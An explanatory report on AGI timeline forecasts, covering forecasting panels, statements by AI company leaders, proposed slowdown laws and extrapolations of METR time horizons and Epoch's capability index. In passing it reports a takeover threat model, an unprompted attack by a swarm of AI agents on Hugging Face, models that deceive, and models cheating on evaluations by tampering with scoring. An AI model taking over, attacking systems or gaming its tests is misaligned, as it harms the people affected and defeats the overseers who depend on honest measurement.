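Metaculus users wrote precise rules so that arguments about the meaning of AGI could not block a resolution. But those rules reflect what seemed important in the year they were written. A system could automate most office work and research but fail the model-car test, leaving the harder question open, while another might pass every test but be unable to run a research project for a month. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. The market had only seven traders, so the figure illustrates the concern but is not a reliable estimate.

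LEAP's AGI question leaves the final judgement to the panel, which can consider abilities that nobody thought to list in 2026. But the forecast then depends on people's future opinions as well as on what machines can do, and in 2050 some members may insist on a stricter standard than the written one. LEAP is due to run for only three years, so there will be no panel to vote in 2050 unless FRI extends it or appoints a successor. In FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, members forecast when a single person, Nick Bostrom, would affirm that AGI exists.

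Forecasts of opinion are also easy to misreport. For one of LEAP's early questions, members predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The experts' average was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why the two differ. Someone nearly certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and so answer 25%. FRI corrected its wording after critics pointed out the error. For the AGI question, members instead estimate the probability that a majority will agree, which avoids this problem but is still a forecast of a vote.

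### Incentives on distant questions

Organisers can encourage honest and careful forecasts by paying for accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes, because stating *q* when she believes *p* raises that penalty by (p − q)².

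The method still works in theory for distant questions, but it pays forecasters very little for careful thought. Suppose a forecaster receives $100 minus $100 times her Brier penalty. Careful thought would lead her to say 50%, but she skips it and writes 30%, which lowers her expected payment by $4. If the organisers pay out in 2050 and she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, that loss is worth about $1.24 today. People are unlikely to spend an afternoon on a question for that amount.

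Prediction markets have the same problem, because traders must tie up their stake until the question resolves. Investors in ordinary financial markets can sell earlier, but they are also betting on many other things. On Metaculus, a reputation for accuracy may matter more than money, but both AGI questions can stay open until about 2200. A user who forecasts AGI in 2027 could be proved wrong within a year or so, while one who forecasts 2060 may have retired before anyone can show that the date was too early. Careful users will still try to be accurate, but their scores give them little help.

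LEAP partly addresses this by mixing distant questions with nearer ones. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The superforecasters' date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Answers like these give members a track record within a few years. That record is evidence of how accurate their AGI dates are only if both kinds of forecast require the same skill.

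### Does short-range skill carry over?

The evidence for superforecasters' skill is good for short-range forecasts. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecast for 2047 looks about 25 times further ahead than 300 days. Researchers have little data at that range because few want to wait decades for results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but a single study cannot show that the skill extends to AI.

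A more specific reason to doubt these forecasts is that good forecasters' usual method may not suit AI. They start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the case at hand. This works well for elections and wars, which have many precedents. No earlier technology has automated nearly all office work, so the method starts from a low figure and the forecast depends mostly on the adjustments. Forecasters who instead extend a trend, such as the steady improvement of AI systems with more computing power, start from a theory. Such theories usually mislead forecasters, but this one may have been right. Astral Codex Ten calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because top forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a LEAP member, reviews his own and others' forecasts and finds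 that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did.

Some forecasting researchers reply that these misses are a single miss. Many AI abilities improve together, so a forecaster who misjudges the general pace will get dozens of questions wrong at once. Two independent events that each have a 5% chance should both happen about once in 400 cases, but if both depend entirely on the same surprise, they should both happen once in 20. This reply explains one bad year better than a run of them, because forecasters had time to learn from the first. If they kept expecting a return to the slower trend, their method was wrong, and that may affect their long-range dates too.

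Even so, subtracting a few decades from 2047 or 2050 would be hasty. The misses mostly concern tests and business figures, while LEAP's AGI date depends on the last occupation in which AI catches up. Forecasters could underestimate progress in mathematics and still be right that AI will take decades to match good professionals in every occupation.

Replacing the panel with AI forecasters would not solve the problem either. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest on short-term questions, in September 2026, but Astral Codex Ten includes AI systems among the forecasters who have underestimated AI progress. FRI researchers told its author that when these systems are told to assume fast progress, they raise all their AI-related estimates without working out what that assumption implies.

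Panels are most useful for showing the range of informed opinion and how it changes. Murphy and colleagues find that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between people. If that split held for the AGI date, a typical expert's curve would be about 70% as wide as the panel's combined curve, since width grows with the square root of variance. A reader who consulted a single confident expert would then miss much of the uncertainty. The panel's median is better evidence of what experts think than of when AGI will arrive. Most of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict.

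## What company leaders and prominent scientists say

According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, about twenty years before the LEAP experts' median date. He and other company leaders have seen systems that nobody outside their firms has used. They also use their predictions to raise money, hire staff and lobby governments.

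Most individual forecasts come from interviews, so they are worded more loosely than survey questions. Amodei gave his on a podcast in February, which thezvi (2026) summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Christiano appeared on the same show in November, and thezvi (2026) quotes the main passages in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The latest figure for Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, comes from Inc. Russia. Reed (2026) summarises a June interview with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects such early dates in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.

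| Speaker | When | Milestone | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Late 2025 | AGI | More or less behind us already | Marcus, quoting an interviewer |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down | thezvi |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% by 2028 | Inc. Russia |
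| Geoffrey Irving, Resolution | June 2026 | Superintelligence | Could arrive within two to three years | Reed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre | 90% within ten years, possibly much sooner | thezvi |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | October 2025 | Superintelligence | Possibly less than a decade away | OpenAI livestream |
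| Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
| Gary Marcus | June 2026 | AGI with every human cognitive ability | Not this decade | Marcus |

### The milestone behind each date

Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast by years between January and October 2026. At Davos in January, he put AGI five to ten years away. Marcus quotes him as defining it there as a system with every cognitive ability that people have, including the inventiveness of an Einstein or a Mozart, as well as physical skill. Around the start of June he spoke of 2030, give or take a year, and by October of two to three years. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with agents, which are systems that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision. In April, though, Hassabis listed abilities that AI still lacked, such as learning from new experience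 after training, remembering details over long tasks and reasoning without elementary mistakes. If he now has a less capable system in mind than the one he defined in January, part of the change in his forecast comes from the new definition and not from new evidence.

Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, which is harder to achieve. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. In December 2025, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, in the early 2030s. That is later than Hassabis now expects an equally difficult milestone, yet headlines present both men as forecasting AGI by 2028.

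In September, Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The later increase to 65% is less reliable. Inc. Russia reports it without saying where he announced it, and refers only to "AGI" rather than minimal AGI. Its Russian phrase can also mean either "before 2028" or "by 2028", which matters for a date so close.

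Legg first published the 50% forecast in late 2011, as IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* recounts. He reasoned from the growth of computing power and data, which he expected to continue for decades. Holding a forecast steady for so long requires good news along the way. If AGI had the same chance of arriving in each of the 17 years to the end of 2028, then by the end of 2025, with three years left and no AGI, the remaining chance would have been only about 12%:

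1 − 0.5^(3/17) ≈ 0.12

A forecaster who put most of the probability on the later years would have needed less good news. Even so, Legg must have thought progress was making up for the years that had passed.

Quartz summarises Amodei's "country of geniuses" as millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates and work at machine speed. In February he stood by his estimate of a 90% chance that this will happen within ten years, and thought it could happen within a few years, possibly in 2026. His main doubt was about work that a computer cannot check. Developers can train a system to program by rewarding code that passes tests, but no quick test shows whether a novel or a business strategy is good. Amodei says that skills from checkable work do carry over to other work, and that even if they did not, AI would still master everything checkable, including software engineering.

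### Why Christiano expects faster progress

Two recent developments changed Christiano's view. One was METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The other was the many mathematical results that AI helped to produce in October, which he argues surpassed the previous decade's, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asks what would happen if machine learning saw the same surge. He concedes that research there is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts more money and attention because AI companies badly want to automate it. He sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years.

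Christiano fears a takeover, which he defines as AI systems being so firmly in control that a person trying to stop them would be like one trying to stop the US military. He gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and an even chance of a takeover if developers proceed at full speed. Multiplying these gives about one in six, which is consistent with his separate statement that the risk for the coming year is "significantly more than" 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He told his lecture audience that such figures are subjective opinions, unsupported by any quantitative model or set of comparable past cases.

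Christiano's opinion has also changed a great deal. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel summarised his 2023 timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano now says that expecting slower progress was his most obvious mistake. Others who accept the same evidence draw weaker conclusions. For example, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

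### What the sceptics think is missing

Marcus accepts Hassabis's January definition and the reasons Hassabis gave then for expecting a longer wait. Hassabis argued that proving a conjecture is easier than thinking of one that opens up a field, and that explaining known physics is easier than inventing general relativity. He also said that a system must be able to found a new style of art, not just imitate old ones, and that robots remain far behind human athletes. The two men's forecasts were compatible in January, because Hassabis's range of five to ten years fell mostly outside this decade.

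On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed the main technical checks, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, has not yet recognised it. The proof does not meet Marcus's standard, because Claude solved a problem that somebody else, Bernhard Riemann, had posed in 1859. A new approach to quantum gravity, which a physicist developed with GPT-6 Astra, comes closer to the kind of invention Marcus demands, but physicists are still debating the theory, and the AI did not create it alone.

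Marcus's June forecast is therefore consistent with these results. But almost no living person would meet his standard, so the forecast gives little reassurance about what less inventive systems could do.

Language models learn mostly by predicting text. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks this does not give them a good enough model of the physical world to foresee the results of their actions and plan accordingly, so he favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data. If he is right, larger language models will keep improving at tests without becoming generally intelligent.

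Karpathy has doubts about AI systems' reliability and ability to learn. He argues that raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much effort as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, as he found working on self-driving cars at Tesla. The later improvements matter in long tasks. If one mistake ruins a 100-step task, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only 37% of its attempts (0.99^100), while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. He also points out that today's agents do not keep learning from experience as a new employee does. When Patel pressed Amodei on this in February, Amodei answered that broad training plus what a model learns within a single task may be enough.

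The two camps agree on much of what AI still can't do but disagree about how long the gaps will last. In estimating a decade, Karpathy assumes that people will close them at roughly the usual pace of research, whereas Christiano expects AI to do a growing share of that research.

### From a warning to proposed limits

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), as did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no date or probability, so people with very different forecasts could sign it.

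The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a period that would "test who we are as a species" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He worried about whether political and social institutions could handle so much power. By September he was calling for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he came to this view because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives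 could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believes even "an extra year or two" of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. Altman accepted the first step for OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this reply doesn't commit Musk to any particular policy. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown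 and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
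- Government bodies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days.
- Regulators could stop training or deployment if a company's safeguards did not match its model's abilities.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are large and he thinks developers can build it safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) criticises him for never explaining why he thinks developers can build it safely or saying whether he would want a pause that bound everyone.

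On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. Society could relax the limits as safety methods improve. They argue that people may be unable to control a system they cannot understand, even if developers succeed in giving it the right goals. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. Lower scores mean better prediction, but nobody has shown at what score a model becomes uncontrollable.

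### What a slowdown would do to the dates

Christiano's one-in-three figure and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts both assume no deliberate slowdown. How much a slowdown would change them depends on its form. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

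Suppose, for illustration, that a superhuman AI researcher is three model generations away and would arrive in mid-2027 without any delays. Three 14-day waits would add at most six weeks, and the postponed training about six more, which would move the date to the autumn. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to six to nine months and could move it to early 2028. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the older model while they wait. Restrictions on one company might not delay the first arrival at all if a rival continued at full speed.

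Governments would probably need stronger measures to gain Amodei's extra year or two. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes reducing the computing power that companies use to develop frontier models. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or study safety, so expensive chips would not have to sit idle. Christiano would pause research on new capabilities until security and alignment catch up. He warns that a pause is fragile without better security, because thieves could steal a dangerous model and leave the cautious company in a closer race than before.

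### Interests, inside knowledge and costly statements

Leaders have obvious reasons to exaggerate. A company can attract investors more easily if it may soon automate most intellectual work than if it just has a useful programming tool. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei made his September call while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A slowdown that holds every company to the same pace can also protect the leading company, and Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public.

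Selection bias also partly explains why founders agree, because people who expected little from AI seldom started companies to build it. Legg became interested in AGI in 2001 after reading Ray Kurzweil's predictions of superhuman intelligence, and Amodei entered the field in 2014 because he already thought it would transform medicine. Sceptics have stakes too. LeCun, for example, has started a company to develop his alternative to language models.

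A statement is informative to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. In terms of odds:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement | true) ÷ P(statement | false)

A chief executive might have a 95% chance of predicting AGI by 2030 if it were coming by then, and an 80% chance if it were not. A listener who gave AGI by 2030 a 30% chance should then raise that estimate only to 34% on hearing the prediction. If the executive instead made a sacrifice that was four times as likely when AGI was close, the estimate should rise to 63%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the sacrifice behind a statement matters more than the speaker's fame.

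Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made some sacrifices. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. OpenAI says that its September pause in training came at "a real competitive cost". Yet *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that both companies have kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic continues smaller research projects during its delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. In the same essay, he described how Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software, so his warning also advertised Claude, whether or not he intended it to. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

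Inside knowledge is a better reason to listen to AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws on unpublished data and reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Outsiders could not have learned this from public tests, but Anthropic chose what to disclose, and more code need not mean proportionally better AI. Evaluators embedded in the companies could reduce the problem of selective disclosure, although thezvi complains that companies have not given them the full access they promised.

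Christiano has less to gain commercially from saying that AI is dangerous, and the pause he wants would cost OpenAI money, whose foundation he helps to govern. But he also runs an alignment research centre, so concern about AI makes his work look more important. His change of mind since 2023 is more informative than his general worry, because his interest in alignment long predates that change.

Karpf's central objection is that the industry should not have the power to police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. That objection does not make the forecast less likely to be true, and Amodei partly accepts it by asking for laws that would bind his own company.

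### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

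The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and a frightening headline leaves less of it for immediate harms.

But the experiments measured only how a few headlines affected ordinary readers' concerns, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. Newspapers, legislatures and research funders also have limited space, time and money, so attention to extinction could displace their other work even if public concern about bias stayed the same.

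The current dispute over American legislation shows how that might happen. Amodei wants any federal law on frontier AI to let states pass stricter rules in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. thezvi agrees about frontier safety but would let federal law override the states on matters such as deepfakes and child safety. In such a bargain, states could lose power over present harms in exchange for federal protection against catastrophic ones, even if voters remained just as worried about deepfakes.

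## Extrapolating measured capabilities

Christiano and Hassabis came to expect very capable AI sooner, partly because of rapid recent progress. Outsiders can check some of that progress, because two organisations publish measurements that go back years. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete, and Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score. Extending either series gives a date without polling anyone, but someone still has to choose which trend to extend and what level counts as very capable AI.

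### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests go out of date quickly. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, a test cannot measure further improvement, and scores on a harder replacement cannot be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them.

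METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on tasks in software engineering and AI research, which ranged from single steps of a few seconds to projects of up to 16 hours. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fitted a logistic curve to its results:

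P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A time horizon always refers to how long tasks take a person. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, and it will still fail some tasks that take a person much less than four hours.

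### One series, several doubling times

Most of the values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026). The value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the value for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The latest value comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from a press report on METR's November update.

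| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January with a larger set of tasks, and the doubling time then depended heavily on the starting year. It was 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are mostly near four months. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and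 Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Faisal gives 3.6 months for METR's November update.

These differences compound. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days. The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models, and the most recent of them have the least certain horizons.

A seven-month doubling time now looks too slow for recent models. Cotra calculated in January that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed that by September. Going from 16 hours in March to a 40-hour week takes 1.3 doublings, which at four months each would take until late August, shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September. This match is limited evidence for the four-month rate, because 16 hours was a minimum and METR measured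 the newer models on different tasks.

The fast growth since 2024 may not last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company can quickly multiply its spending on a method that uses 2% of its computing power, but not on one that already uses half. If Faisal's figure is right, the slowdown had not appeared by November.

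### From 16 hours to a working month or year

Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, and going to a working year of 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the wait from March 2026.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
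| 4 months | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

All six dates start from the same measurement, but they range from next month, with the fastest rate and the easier target, to more than three years away, with the slowest rate and the harder target.

Forecasts also depend on the starting point, which is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours, a spread of 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that uncertainty alone could move a forecast by more than a year. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also delays the date. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Mythos had a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% on METR's chart. A horizon of a working year at that reliability is therefore two doublings further away than at 50%, which adds eight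 months at the four-month rate.

AGI and automated coders are not defined by a time horizon, so forecasters have to judge how long a horizon each one requires. Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires for an automated coder, at 80% success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change alone brought his date forward by about six months, assuming horizons double every four months.

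The table is also based on a constant doubling time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd relays a common argument that the doubling time should shrink, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks has most of the skills it needs for projects lasting several months. One reader replied that junior programmers who can build a feature over a few weeks are not necessarily ready to lead a project lasting years. If long projects need different skills, the doubling time could lengthen when the horizon reaches them.

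### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks cover only software and research. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, combining 37 benchmarks into one score per model, according to Todd. The method resembles METR's, but Epoch AI infers how difficult each test is from the models' scores and does not time people:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once.

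Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope, a, of 0.1. A model rated 140 should score 50% on it, one rated 150 should score 73%, and one rated 160 should score 88%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 160, the model rated 150 should score only 27%. Scores from models that have taken both tests show how much harder the second one is. Epoch AI can then compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard test, and can keep adding new models to the index as long as people write harder benchmarks.

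The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5 is therefore 20 points ahead, but it makes no sense to call it 15% more capable. Using the wrong model to set the scale shifts the scores. Todd was told that Anthropic had set a later version of Sonnet to 130 in its own edition of the index, which made its figures too high.

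Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4. These figures agree well with METR's, but they add little independent support because the rule comes from comparing the two measures on the same models.

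### Did progress speed up in 2024 and again in 2026?

Epoch AI believes that a faster trend began in early 2024, and METR's time horizons show a similar change. It is harder to say whether that counts as faster progress in intelligence. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that the choice of scale can make the same history look steady or explosive. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more hours to the horizon (from 5 to 12) than all the progress before it (from 0 to 5), but it was only about 1.3 doublings.

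This is a good reason not to infer an explosion from a chart of hours. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the pace changed suddenly in 2024, because switching from one smooth scale to another can turn a straight line into a curve but cannot produce a sharp bend. But with only a few leading models a year, it is difficult to tell a sharp bend from a gentle curve.

The dispute about 2026 began with Mythos. It made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index, but outside estimates put it roughly on Epoch AI's existing trend. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, on which Mythos was especially strong. He thought the jump was most plausibly due to chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training. He proposed watching whether Mythos reached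 a time horizon of six hours at 80% success. METR's chart showed four hours, which was below that mark but four times the figure he gave for Opus 4.6.

Public models have since shown little sign of another break in the trend. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch AI's figure, and the two come from different versions of the index. The evidence for a larger acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but argues that METR's assessment of Anthropic, which included internal models, rules out that interpretation. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear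 to explain much of it.

### Noise, reliability and cheating

METR needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it cannot, and by early 2026 few of its tasks were too hard for the best models, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The longest task took about 30 hours, according to Todd, so METR could not measure a 40-hour horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks in November to address this. But long tasks are expensive to time, and Cotra notes that METR had often guessed the human time for them even in the older collection. Adding longer tasks therefore replaces the error from having too few hard tasks with error from guessed times.

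Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. Todd puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours for 50% success and 1 hour for 80%. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about 8 seconds. Doubling every four months, that horizon would take about four years to reach 14 hours.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. It expects the horizon at high reliability to follow a similar trend, since the trends at 50% and 80% are alike. Even if METR is right, the high-reliability horizon starts lower, so AI would become able to do jobs that tolerate no errors years later than the headline figure suggests. Many jobs tolerate errors, because a colleague checks the work or the AI can try again.

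Cheating can also distort the results. A program scores METR's original tasks, so a model may be able to pass by tampering with the scoring or finding the answer instead of working it out. Success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so a little cheating can greatly lengthen the measured horizon. A model that honestly completes 40% of 16-hour tasks and cheats on another 10% would appear to have a 16-hour horizon. If its success rate fell as slowly as Todd's figures for Opus 4.6 imply, its honest horizon would be about 7 hours. Evaluators can inspect the attempts and count cheating as failure, but that can make the measured horizon too short if the model could have done the tasks honestly.

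### Tidy tasks

A task that a program can score must have a clear goal and a checkable result. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other ways METR has said its tasks differ from real ones: they have no other agents to coordinate with or compete against, few limits on resources, and little penalty for mistakes. METR has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people grade the whole piece of work than when a program scores it.

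METR's November update included work that requires judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on Epoch AI's own office work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

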